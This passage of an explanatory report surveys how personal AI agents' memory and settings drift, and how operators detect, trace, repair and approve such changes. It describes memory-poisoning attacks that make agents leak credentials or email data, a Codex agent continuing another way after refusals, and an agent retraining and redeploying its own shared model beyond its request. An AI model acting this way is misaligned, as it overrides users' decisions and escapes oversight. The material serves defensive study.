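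Separating memory by trust does little about harm that starts with the owner. Ruth's two notes record her own instructions, so both would go straight into the trusted zone.

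## Can tests of behaviour reveal drift and trace its cause?

A test of the agent's behaviour could expose a problem with Ruth's two notes, which look harmless when read. She could copy the agent into a sandbox, send it an invented enquiry about teaching work, ask for the weekly schedule, and see who would receive the children's addresses. Running the same test on the approved baseline would show whether the problem is new. Tests like this can detect harm that a check of the notes would miss, but they need many runs when the harm is rare, and they cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

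### Running the same tasks twice

A paired test compares what the agent does on the same tasks with its current persistent state and with its approved baseline. Everything else stays fixed, including the model version, the requests, the mailbox contents and the tools' responses. Dabas and colleagues used a paired design to compare biased memories with neutral ones. If behaviour differs more between the two states than between repeated runs with the same state, the stored state is the likely cause.

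Each run needs its own disposable copy of the agent, because a note saved during one task could affect the next. Comparing tool calls and their arguments also makes sense, since the wording of an answer varies even when the agent does the same thing.

The number of runs depends on how rare the behaviour is. To detect a rise in unsafe actions from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

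n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 2% to 5%, this gives 585 runs. A slightly more exact formula gives about 590, and the table uses that formula with a baseline rate of 2%.

| Unsafe actions with the current state | Independent runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3,800 |
| 5% | 590 |
| 10% | 140 |
| 20% | 46 |

At two minutes a run, the comparison between 2% and 5% takes about 39 hours of agent time. Small changes in benchmark scores also take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

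Matching the runs task by task can reduce the number of runs needed, because only tasks with different outcomes count as evidence. If six tasks switch from safe to unsafe and none switches back, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. In the best case, where every task that was unsafe before is still unsafe, about 260 pairs are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 5%. If outcomes vary a lot between repeated runs of the same task, matching loses most of this advantage.

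Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't produce independent runs either. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found that none of 141 successful attacks left a particular trace in the agent's log. If those were 141 independent trials, the true share of successful attacks that leave the trace would probably be below 2.7%. But the attacks came from only nine scenarios, and a sample size of nine raises that upper limit to 29.9%.

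An operator who runs 50 tasks per version and finds no significant difference has learned little, because by the formula above, a test of that size has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allows three verdicts. A new version fails if the drop in its pass rate is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes if the test found no significant drop and had enough power to detect one. Any other result is inconclusive.

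The choice of tasks can matter more than their number. In all 360 trials of one of Leong's experiments, GPT-4.1 received a planted example of copying emails to an outsider, usually as the top search result. It followed the example in all 60 trials where it wrote meeting follow-ups and in none of the 60 where it wrote compliance reports. A test suite made up only of compliance reports would have missed the planted example. Tests can miss dormant notes in the same way.

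### Removing one memory and rerunning

A paired test of the whole state can show that behaviour has changed, but not which memory changed it. To find out, a tester can return the agent to the moment before it acted, remove or rewrite one memory, and let it continue. If the action changes, that memory probably contributed.

*DriftGuard* gives the example of an agent that retrieves five memories while booking a flight. One looks suspicious by the usual text measures but has no effect. Another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's credentials there while reporting a successful booking. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory prevents the leak.

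To neutralise a memory, the DriftGuard team has a language model remove the suspected harmful instruction and keep the useful facts. The agent then continues from the same point with the original memory and with the rewritten one, using the same model, tool state and random seed. The team records four causal events:

| Event | What has to happen when the memory is neutralised |
|---|---|
| Action change | The agent's next step uses a different tool, different arguments or a different sequence of calls |
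| Attack removal | An attack that had succeeded now fails |
| Violation removal | The agent no longer breaks a rule that it had broken |
| Task recovery | A task that had failed now succeeds |

The memory drift score is the list of four yes-or-no answers. A memory scores (1, 0, 1, 0) if it changed the next step and led to a rule violation but had no effect on the other two. The team repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority answer for each event. With four retrieved memories, this requires about 15 continuations for each agent action, which is far too slow for live use.

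The team therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the four answers from information available before the agent acts. The detector treats the highest of the four predicted probabilities as the memory's risk. If the risk exceeds a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

The team tested the detector on three sets of memory-poisoning attacks, with three different models running the agent. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with the detector set to flag 10% of harmless memories. The last column can be calculated from the others.

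| Attack set | Memories that cause drift | Caught by Claude Opus 5 given examples | Caught by DriftGuard | DriftGuard's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53.2% | 66.8% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 19% |

DriftGuard did better than much larger models that had only instructions and examples, which suggests that training on reruns helps. Without the agent's recent history, its accuracy on AgentPoison, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the same memory can be risky at one point in a task and harmless at another.

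Most of the flags were still wrong, and they would be wrong far more often in ordinary use. If one retrieved memory in 1,000 were harmful and the detector performed as it did on MPBench, about one flag in 180 would be correct. Wrongly rewriting a memory does less damage than wrongly deleting it, but task success still collapsed when the team set the threshold so low that the system rewrote nearly every memory.

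DriftGuard worked well as a live defence, with thresholds chosen for each benchmark. On Mem2ActBench, it cut the success rate of dormant "sleeper" attacks from 77.4% to 3.3%, and task success rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. Across three benchmarks and three kinds of attack, between 3.3% and 6.2% of attacks still succeeded. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds per task, about 80% of which was spent on rewriting. The next-fastest defence tested added 6.19 seconds.

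These tests use planted memories, although the paper uses the word "drift". They don't show whether the detector would detect conditions gradually disappearing from an agent's own summaries. An operator would also need labelled examples from their own agent to set the threshold, and the team's thresholds ranged from 0.033 to 0.093 across the three benchmarks.

### Auditing after something has gone wrong

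An audit after the fact can use slow reruns because it examines only the failures somebody has noticed. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a harmful action and the memories the agent retrieved for it. They remove each memory in turn, rerun the request, and measure how much the harm falls. They combine this measure with a consistency score, which rises when a memory contradicts others on a similar subject, and delete the memories with the highest combined scores.

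The method was tested on two tasks. In one, planted memories made the agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions containing the word "food". In the other, planted memories made a shopping agent buy a particular brand when someone asked for a toothbrush. With GPT-4o, the audit cut attack success from 70% to zero on the questions and from 83.3% to zero on the shopping task. Deleting the same number of memories at random had no benefit.

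Those zeros depend on how much weight the audit gives the reruns. No attacks succeeded at a weight of 0.6, but between 29% and 36% still did at 0.4 or 0.8. An operator with no known attack to tune against couldn't tell which setting was right.

The audit also stops working when the bad memories support one another. On the questions, it removed the attack completely when 20% of the memory was poisoned, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 60% of the time. Removing one bad memory changes little if others lead to the same action, and a large group of bad memories no longer looks inconsistent. Gradual drift could cause the same problem, because an agent that acts on a mistaken note tends to save more notes that agree with it.

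### What the log has to contain

Both methods require knowing which memories the agent saw. Leong shows that whether the log of tool calls contains this information depends on how the agent gets its memories. Some agents call a search tool, which leaves an entry in the log, but in others the surrounding software inserts memories into the prompt without leaving an entry there.

Leong looked for attacks in which a stored instruction makes the agent send information to an outsider. In the log, such an attack appears as a memory lookup followed by a message or a shared document. This pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks where the agent could get the attacker's address only through a logged lookup. When the software itself inserted the planted memory, the log did not show the agent retrieving it in any of the 141 successful attacks mentioned earlier.

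A classifier trained on such logs separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. But its training data contained no ordinary sessions, and ordinary sessions often look the same. Looking up a client's address before writing to them is one of the main uses of memory. Across 13 models, the pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. Suppose 1% of sessions are attacks, and the detector catches 98% of them while flagging 24.7% of the rest. The share of alarms that are correct is then

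0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.2445) = 3.9%

or about one in 26. Checking whether the recipient was outside the company didn't solve the problem, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate external emails in the test. Requiring both signs still flagged 58 of them. An earlier version of the paper had recommended the pattern as a preliminary filter, and Leong withdrew the recommendation.

The missing log entries are easier to fix than the false alarms. Leong points out that standard monitoring formats already have a category for memory retrieval, so the software can record which memories it inserts. This would help less with an agent like OpenClaw, which loads all of MEMORY.md at once. The log would show that the agent had read the file, but not which line affected its behaviour. If the file held 200 notes, testing each one by removing it and rerunning the agent would take at least 200 reruns.

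### Searching through snapshots

Dated snapshots allow a much faster search. Suppose the agent behaved well at the baseline, behaves badly now, and has had 256 changes in between. The operator tests the snapshot after change 128. If the bad behaviour is already there, the cause is among the first 128 changes; otherwise it is among the last 128. Each test halves the number of candidate changes, so eight tests are enough to find one responsible change. Programmers search for bugs this way, and git has a command for it, `git bisect`.

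This search works best when the bad behaviour happens nearly every time. If each round gives the right answer with 95% probability, all eight are right only 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time. For 95% confidence in the final result, each round must be about 99.4% reliable. If the behaviour has risen only from 2% to 5%, reaching that reliability would take well over a thousand runs per round. The operator should therefore look for a request that reliably triggers the problem, then use it in the search.

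The search can also mislead when several changes act together. Suppose Ruth tests whether her agent answers a message from her doctor without asking her. The agent passes with the week 4 snapshot, because its instructions still require it to ask before sending anything, and fails with the week 5 snapshot. The search identifies the reworded instruction in week 5 as the cause. Restoring that line might fix the test, but the agent would still have access to her whole inbox and permission to send without a prompt. The search misses the earlier changes that made the combination dangerous by granting that access and permission.

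If two notes can each cause the problem alone, the search finds only the earlier one, and deleting it doesn't fix the problem. Removing notes one at a time also fails, because the other note still causes the behaviour. *MemPoison* avoids this in its audit by removing a whole set of related notes at once, but its researchers knew which notes belonged together because they had planted them. An operator would have to guess, and the number of possible combinations would grow as it does for a write-time check.

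### Copies that outlive the original

Finding the original bad note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied its content elsewhere. In the MemoryDojo tests, Yang and colleagues planted one piece of hostile text in a tool's response and tracked it through later sessions in five memory systems. They distinguished between the entries first written from the hostile text and later entries that repeated it. The table shows how often at least one later copy was present when an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved the hostile content.

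| Memory system | Ordinary hostile text | Text optimised for that memory system |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 40% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 18% | 37% |
| Letta | 23% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 22% | 46% |
| Memora | 38% | 52% |

In most of these cases, the agent also retrieved the original. Retrieving the content didn't always lead to harm. With the ordinary text, the agent carried out the attack in at most about a quarter of such sessions. But the test may understate copying, because the team kept retrieved memories out of the record each system saved after a session. The copies came only from what the agent said, did and saw during the task.

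Copies can also take another form, such as a skill. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites the SkillJack experiment, in which 80.0% of attacks that worked through a skill continued after the researchers deleted the poisoned records behind the skill.

A deleted note can come back. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted an itinerary from a personal agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone. An itinerary entry reappeared after the agent had been idle for 11 minutes. The original conversation was still available, so the agent could extract the same information again. To prevent this, an operator has to remove the source or mark it so that the agent doesn't reuse it.

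### Full rollback or selective repair

The simplest repair is to restore a snapshot from before the problem began. *Taming OpenClaw* proposes taking regular snapshots of validated memory and using cryptographic checks to detect any changes to them, but reports no measurements. A full rollback removes every later copy of the problem from the state it restores, including copies nobody has found. It also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. If Ruth went back six weeks, her agent would forget every cancellation and changed phone number from that period.

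Selective repair is meant to remove only what depends on the bad note. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a system that records which memories each claim, plan and action relied on. Given a faulty memory, the system follows these links forward, keeps anything with independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the answer. They compared it with other repairs on 150 shopping, travel and customer-service cases, using GPT-4o. The faulty memories included planted, outdated and badly summarised ones, and some that belonged to another user.

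| Repair | Answer corrected | Of those, failed again later | Corrected and stayed correct | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every retrieved memory | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Audit adapted from MemAudit | 32.0% | 29.2% | 23% | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| A model judges what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
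| Follow the links, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

The fourth column combines the second and third, and the methods rank differently there. Selective reruns corrected the most answers at first, but using the model's judgement produced more corrections that lasted. Rerunning nearly every step did best, but used about four times the resources of selective reruns. Outdated memories caused most of the repeat failures. Erasing all memory did poorly, partly because the right answer often depended on harmless notes. Restoring a good snapshot would keep the older harmless notes, so the first row probably understates how well a rollback would work.

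Wang and colleagues identified the faulty memories for every method, although finding them is often the hardest part. The experiment also barely tested the removal of copies, because the system quarantined none of the 143 memories derived from affected material. It classified 141 of them as having independent support. The check for independent support is lenient, since a plan can pass with one unaffected source that supports only part of it.

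Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested the removal of derived items more directly. Their system withdraws every summary, skill or cached result that depends on an invalid source, then rebuilds what it can from sources that remain valid. Exposure to invalid memories fell from 69.8–94.3% to zero, and the system recovered more than 91% of the valid replacements that a full rebuild would have produced. Reaching zero requires a complete record of which items were derived from which sources. *MemTX* (2026), which repairs memory in a similar way, reports that it can't repair unrecorded derivations.

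Some notes can't be repaired automatically even when their origin is known. *memorywire* (2026) reports that provenance and rollback were the effective ways to recover a poisoned memory, while filters for suspicious text did little better than doing nothing. But when a harmful instruction was part of an otherwise legitimate note from a trusted source, none of the automatic methods that preserved the rest of the memory could remove it. The system sets such notes aside for a person to review.

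An operator can also weaken a suspect memory without deleting it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, add small random changes to each memory's embedding and look for memories that respond unusually. Their system gradually lowers the weight of those memories in later searches, but they can regain it if they prove useful. This cut the success of one kind of attack on a medical-records agent by over 95%. The method assumes that only a small share of memories are bad, so it may not suit an agent whose notes have been drifting for months.

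An agent's own report that it has deleted something is not enough to confirm a repair. *MemSecBench* (2026) judges a repair by comparing snapshots from before and after it, and checks that every harmless memory the agent needs to keep has survived. Rerunning the original paired test would show whether the behaviour has changed too. If the repaired version does worse, the operator needs to be able to reject it. In *Safe Personal RSI*, none of 20 attempts to repair an agent's prompt templates passed verification, and two fixed the known problems but made the agent less useful.

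Repairing memory cannot undo what the agent has already done outside it. *MemTX* logs the reversible actions that need compensation but doesn't carry it out, and it records the other actions as irreversible. If Ruth's agent has already emailed the children's addresses to a stranger, she can at least use that record to find out which families to call.

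## Which changes should need approval, and does approval work?

An approval rule might have prevented the leak, and spared Ruth from having to call those families, by holding back certain changes until a person accepted them. Organisations already manage changes to their computer systems this way, a practice called change control. It suits agents only if so few changes need approval that somebody reads each request properly, and experiments suggest that people often approve requests without reading them properly.

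### How change control works

NIST (2019), the US standards institute, describes nine steps in SP 800-128, its guide to managing system configurations. Applied to week 4, when Ruth let her agent send mail without a prompt, they would look like this:

1. Ruth or the agent requests the change.
2. The software records the request and the reason for it.
3. Somebody decides whether this kind of change needs control. A new grant does, while a pupil's new phone number doesn't.
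4. Somebody analyses the effect on security. The agent can already read Ruth's personal inbox, so it could now answer anyone who writes to her.
5. A copy of the agent handles sample messages in a sandbox.
6. A reviewer approves or refuses the change.
7. An authorised person makes the change.
8. Somebody verifies the result, including whether the saved rule covers more than the reviewer approved.
9. The reviewer closes the request.

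The organisation then updates its baseline and keeps the old version. Ruth did steps 1, 6 and 7 with one click and skipped the rest. Skipping step 4 was the most serious mistake, because NIST argues that change control improves security only when somebody evaluates the security impact.

Step 3 keeps the process manageable by letting organisations exempt some kinds of change or approve them in advance, so these go ahead without further analysis. Emergency changes can also go ahead, with a review as soon as practical afterwards. That would suit an agent that has to repair its own startup script overnight.

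NIST also recommends that at least one authorised person other than the requester vet each change, even on a small system where the review board has only two members. The same process appears as control CM-3 in NIST's catalogue of security controls. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an online copy of the control, systems with a moderate or high security impact also need security and privacy representatives on the board, and an organisation can set up an automatic response to unauthorised changes.

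This separation of duties is hard to achieve with a personal agent. Ruth is an independent reviewer when the agent proposes an edit and she decides whether to accept it. But most of her six changes began because she was irritated by a missed message or another prompt, so she would have been approving her own requests.

The approval process also needs access restrictions, because without them people can make changes outside it. OpenClaw's template includes an instruction for the agent to tell its user about edits to SOUL.md, but the file remains writable. Enforcing approval would mean having the agent save a proposed version elsewhere and allowing only the reviewer's account to replace the original.

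### Sorting changes by what they make possible

Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't work. When OpenClaw agents needed approval for every lasting edit, they held back most of the harmless ones too. Approval shouldn't depend on the size of a change either, since deleting just three words, "ask before sending", can remove a safeguard. It would be better to base the decision on what the change would let the agent do that it couldn't do before.

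| Change | What it could make possible | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A note recording a fact or a preference | Mostly better or worse answers | Save it, with a log entry |
| A note containing a standing instruction | Action that nobody requested at the time | Wait for a person |
| An edit to an instruction file | Different goals, or fewer questions to the owner | Wait |
| A new or wider grant | Action without a prompt | Wait, and set an end date |
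| A new skill, tool address or tool definition | Unfamiliar code, or data sent to a new place | Wait |
| A new scheduled task | Action with nobody present | Wait |
| A change to logs, alarms, the baseline or this table | Concealment of all the other changes | Wait, with no write access for the agent |
| Removal of a grant | Less access | Make it, with a log entry |

The changes in the last two rows need the most care. Anyone who can edit the alarms can make any other change without triggering them, so the monitoring needs at least as much protection as the agent's access grants. Removing access is usually safe unless it also removes a tool that checks the agent's work.

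The first row is the weak point because a false note can look like a fact, as the planted note about a refund habit did in the OpenClaw experiments. The rule therefore depends on the refund itself requiring approval. An owner who has already given the agent standing permission to issue refunds should be stricter about notes.

Someone also has to decide which changes need approval, and software makes mistakes when it does this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 read the descriptions of 120 tools and labelled what each could do, such as spend money, send messages or delete things. In a simulation where users had banned one kind of action, relying on these labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and blocked 4% of those that should have been allowed. Sending low-confidence cases to the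 user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test set deliberately included difficult tools, but none with deceptive descriptions.

Sorting changes by file is cruder but harder to evade. If every change to AGENTS.md needs approval, nobody has to judge whether each sentence is important. This doesn't help with MEMORY.md, which contains both facts and standing instructions, unless the owner makes the agent keep them in separate files.

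### Three additions for slow drift

In ordinary change control, reviewers consider one request at a time, so they could approve all of Ruth's changes. Three additions to the process would make the combined effect of her changes harder to miss.

The first is to show the reviewer, with every request, all the ways the agent now differs from the approved baseline. Ruth would then have seen the reworded line in week 5 next to everything the agent had gained since week 1. Software should produce this summary directly from the settings and files, because a summary written by the agent could leave out the change that mattered.

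The second addition is a limit on total change between full reviews. NIST notes that an organisation may have to reauthorise a whole system after significant changes, but a series of small ones might never seem significant enough. With a fixed count, nobody has to judge whether the changes are significant. Suppose Ruth allows three expansions of access or autonomy before a full review. The changes in weeks 1 to 3 would use up the allowance, and the request to send mail without a prompt would trigger a full review before it took effect. She would then decide whether she wanted an agent with all these powers, not just whether to remove one prompt.

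A count of changes treats access to one mail folder the same as access to a bank account, and an owner can get around the limit by combining several changes into one. Weighting changes by risk would help, but somebody would have to choose the weights. The limit also achieves nothing if the owner accepts the full review without reading it.

The third addition is an end date for every grant. If Dana's 19 live grants each expired after 30 days, she would face 19 renewals a month and might just approve them with less care. She could reduce the burden by letting the six grants unused for 30 days lapse without asking her, and putting the other 13 on one page for a monthly access review. Any grant she doesn't renew would end. Expiry would sometimes interrupt a job she still wanted, so the agent needs a way to report when a missing grant has stopped a job.

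### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed government advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four other agencies. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May 2026. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Several of their recommendations match the rule above. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Agents should not change their own privileges, and delegations should have expiry timers and a recorded chain of grants. Agents should not have write access to logs, and any request to delete logs should require human approval.

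To detect drift, the agencies recommend logging privilege changes, auditing them regularly, and comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. Auditing privileges is straightforward, but comparing objectives is much harder because a goal can also come from accumulated notes, and the agencies don't explain how to compare those.

A hypothetical case in the guidance shows why a single review at the start isn't enough. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits all of the agent's access, and approves payments without setting off an alarm. A periodic access review might have removed the permissions the agent didn't need. The guidance includes no measurements,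 so it doesn't show how often such reviews succeed.

OWASP lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A co-lead of that entry, writing for OWASP about the Claude Code attack, argues that retained context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials. The attack also altered Claude Code's global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. Changes to hooks and local configuration should therefore need a person's approval too.

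That attack also shows the risk of relying on approval. It began when the user agreed to install a package, without being able to tell from the request that this would change the agent's memory.

### Whether people catch dangerous requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on whether approval works. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a model checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

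The two sets of refusals overlapped heavily. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. In this experiment, a person reviewing the commands the model allowed would have added very little protection.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the idea that frequent prompts train people to accept. But the testers who saw the most prompts may also have been the least careful, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show each dangerous command. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

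They were working in a test environment and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Some may not have understood the commands. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the automated alternative.

Anthropic's usage data is harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that by itself doesn't show careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one request in a thousand were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People reject plans for reasons besides danger, such as preferring another design, but the figure suggests that users engage more when deciding on a whole approach than on one command. This is a reason to group an agent's pending changes into a single summary.

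Some users turn off the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. For those users, frequent prompts have led to less review than occasional prompts would have.

Survey results are more favorable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more interested in permissions than most, and may also overestimate how careful they are.

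However, 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely than others. This supports reserving approval for consequential changes, if the consequences are clear from the request. Doing so would not have helped the Claude Code user, who saw only what looked like an ordinary installation.

Refusing a request may not prevent an unwanted change either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had respected the refusals. Similarly, an agent that can't edit AGENTS.md might write the same rule in MEMORY.md. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

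### Fewer prompts and standing rules

Asking less often should help if prompts wear people down. Yan tested two ways to do this with 113 people who had no professional software background. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

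People in one group decided on every action. In the second group, a model let routine actions run and people decided on the rest. In the third, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
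| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model reduced the number of prompts without improving people's decisions. It sent all seven excess actions to the user for approval. These made up 70% of the prompts, and people still approved nearly half of them. The study took about 11 minutes on average, too little time for much fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts might help more over a working week.

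People who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 66.8% of the excess actions they were asked about. That figure comes from people who were already less opposed, because those who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for that kind of action. But this difference in who was asked can't explain the lower blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

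Yan's study can't establish why user-written rules led to more approvals, because the three designs differed in several ways. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, and the difference between the rules and model groups was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some approvals were also reasonable. The excess action people approved most often was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an owner's confidence in their approval system is poor evidence that it works.

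Software could also learn to answer approval requests for the user. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would share with an assistant in various situations. People often granted too much or too little access. A model that used each person's earlier answers and those of similar users predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 66.9% without that person's earlier answers.

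High accuracy here means predicting what people would choose, including their mistakes. The study used considered answers to hypothetical situations, whereas everyday clicks might mainly reflect that the owner was in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from such clicks could allow more drift than having no prediction, because each careless approval would make it more likely to approve the next change automatically.

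### Where a person is still worth asking

DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, reported in 2019 that teams needing approval from an outside board or senior manager delivered software more slowly, and it found no evidence that their changes failed less often. The survey predates coding agents, and the result may arise because organisations impose more approvals on teams that already have problems. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that a more formal process is automatically safer.

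The case for keeping human approval is that even a poor reviewer stops some harm and sometimes knows things the software doesn't. In Yan's study, people blocked between two fifths and three fifths of the excess actions, all of which would have run if no one had reviewed them. Ruth knows that a message from her doctor is private even if it looks like a routine appointment. Approval also leaves a record, which would have helped in the MJ Rathbun case even if the agent's operator, who was barely involved, had approved every line without thinking.

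No participants in these studies reviewed changes to an agent's instructions or memory. Such changes are much rarer than commands, so reviewing them should cause less fatigue. But they can be harder to judge, because their effects may not appear for weeks. An operator therefore can't use these studies to estimate how many bad changes a weekly review would catch.

Automated checks can cover the many actions that nobody would review. Auto mode initially missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a UK safety company, used to test it, and missed 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An action checker also doesn't replace the cumulative comparison, because an action can fit the current instructions even when those instructions have drifted.

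An operator can measure their own reviewers the way Anthropic measured its testers. Occasionally, the software could add an invented bad change to the approval queue, such as permission to email anyone, and record whether the reviewer refuses it. The software must never apply this change, even if the reviewer approves it. For someone like Ruth, the software would have to choose the moment at random, since she would recognise a test she had planted herself. If she approved most of the invented changes, she would know that her approval gave her little protection and that she should rely more on firm limits.

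## What can change while the stored files stay the same?

Approval rules and baseline comparisons apply to files and settings, but an agent can start behaving differently while all of these match the approved baseline. A different model may be in use, a service that a skill depends on may have changed, or a rule may have dropped out of the text given to the model. And if the agent can edit the baseline or the log, a match is weak evidence that the files and settings are still the ones that were approved.

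### A different model under the same name

An agent's settings usually contain the name of a model. Comparing settings shows when somebody changes the name, but other changes leave it alone.

| What happens | Does the name in the settings change? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner or the agent selects another model | Yes | A comparison of settings |
| The provider points a general name at a newer version | No | The exact version reported with each answer, if the provider supplies it |
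| The software falls back to another model | No | A log of which model answered each request |
| The agent retrains a model on the owner's own machine | Not necessarily | A hash of the model's weights |
| The provider alters how the same model responds | No | Tests of behaviour, at best |

Owners can avoid some unexpected changes by choosing a dated version of a model, if the provider offers one. This works until the provider retires that version, but the owner can at least run a paired test before switching.

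Fallback is harder to control because it can happen in the middle of a task. *A PDF Picked My Model* (Kaplan, 2026) demonstrates this with Claude Code and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Safety classifiers score each request to Fable, along with the surrounding text, for sensitive subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. When Kaplan told Claude Code to use Fable and asked it to summarize a one-page handout on undergraduate biology, an older model, Opus, wrote the summary. The same thing happened when the agent fetched the text from a web page. Claude Code shows a note when it switches, but nobody would see it if the agent were running on a timer at night.

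The classifiers also read the notes that the agent loads. Kaplan's coding agents start by loading notes that include past security research, and Kaplan reports barely being able to use Fable as a result. An agent's memory can therefore affect which model runs, even though the model setting stays the same.

Kaplan chose material likely to trigger the classifiers and works for a company that sells software for recording such switches. Anthropic says most sessions never trigger a switch, and developers who use its API directly get the fallback only if they opt in. But even a rare switch could matter for an agent with many saved approvals, because a resistant model may be all that keeps those approvals harmless.

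An agent's behaviour can also change without a switch to another model. Willison quotes an Anthropic announcement of safeguards that make Fable 5 less effective on certain requests without the user being told. The methods include modifying the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Affected owners would still see the expected model name in every log entry.

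### An agent that retrains its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an agent that changed the weights of its own model. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, published the paper in September 2026.

Irregular ran an open-weights model, whose weights users can download and modify, on its own machines. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated ordinary requests into "kelp", an invented query language, and at first it got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem. Irregular didn't mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version.

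The agent traced the errors to the shared model, trained it further, and replaced the original with the retrained version. Both the application and future copies of the agent then ran on the retrained model.

Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the whole update less reliably. They were more likely to propose it when they had training tools and weights, and less likely when the application itself had a clear fix. This looks more like ordinary engineering than an attempt to escape control. The set-up also favoured retraining because it used an invented language that no model could already have known.

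Retraining had side effects beyond the intended repair. Irregular showed that a model could learn sensitive information during retraining and later reproduce it without access to the source. Deleting a note from the agent's memory would not remove information stored in the weights this way. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Both changes affected every service and agent running on the shared model.

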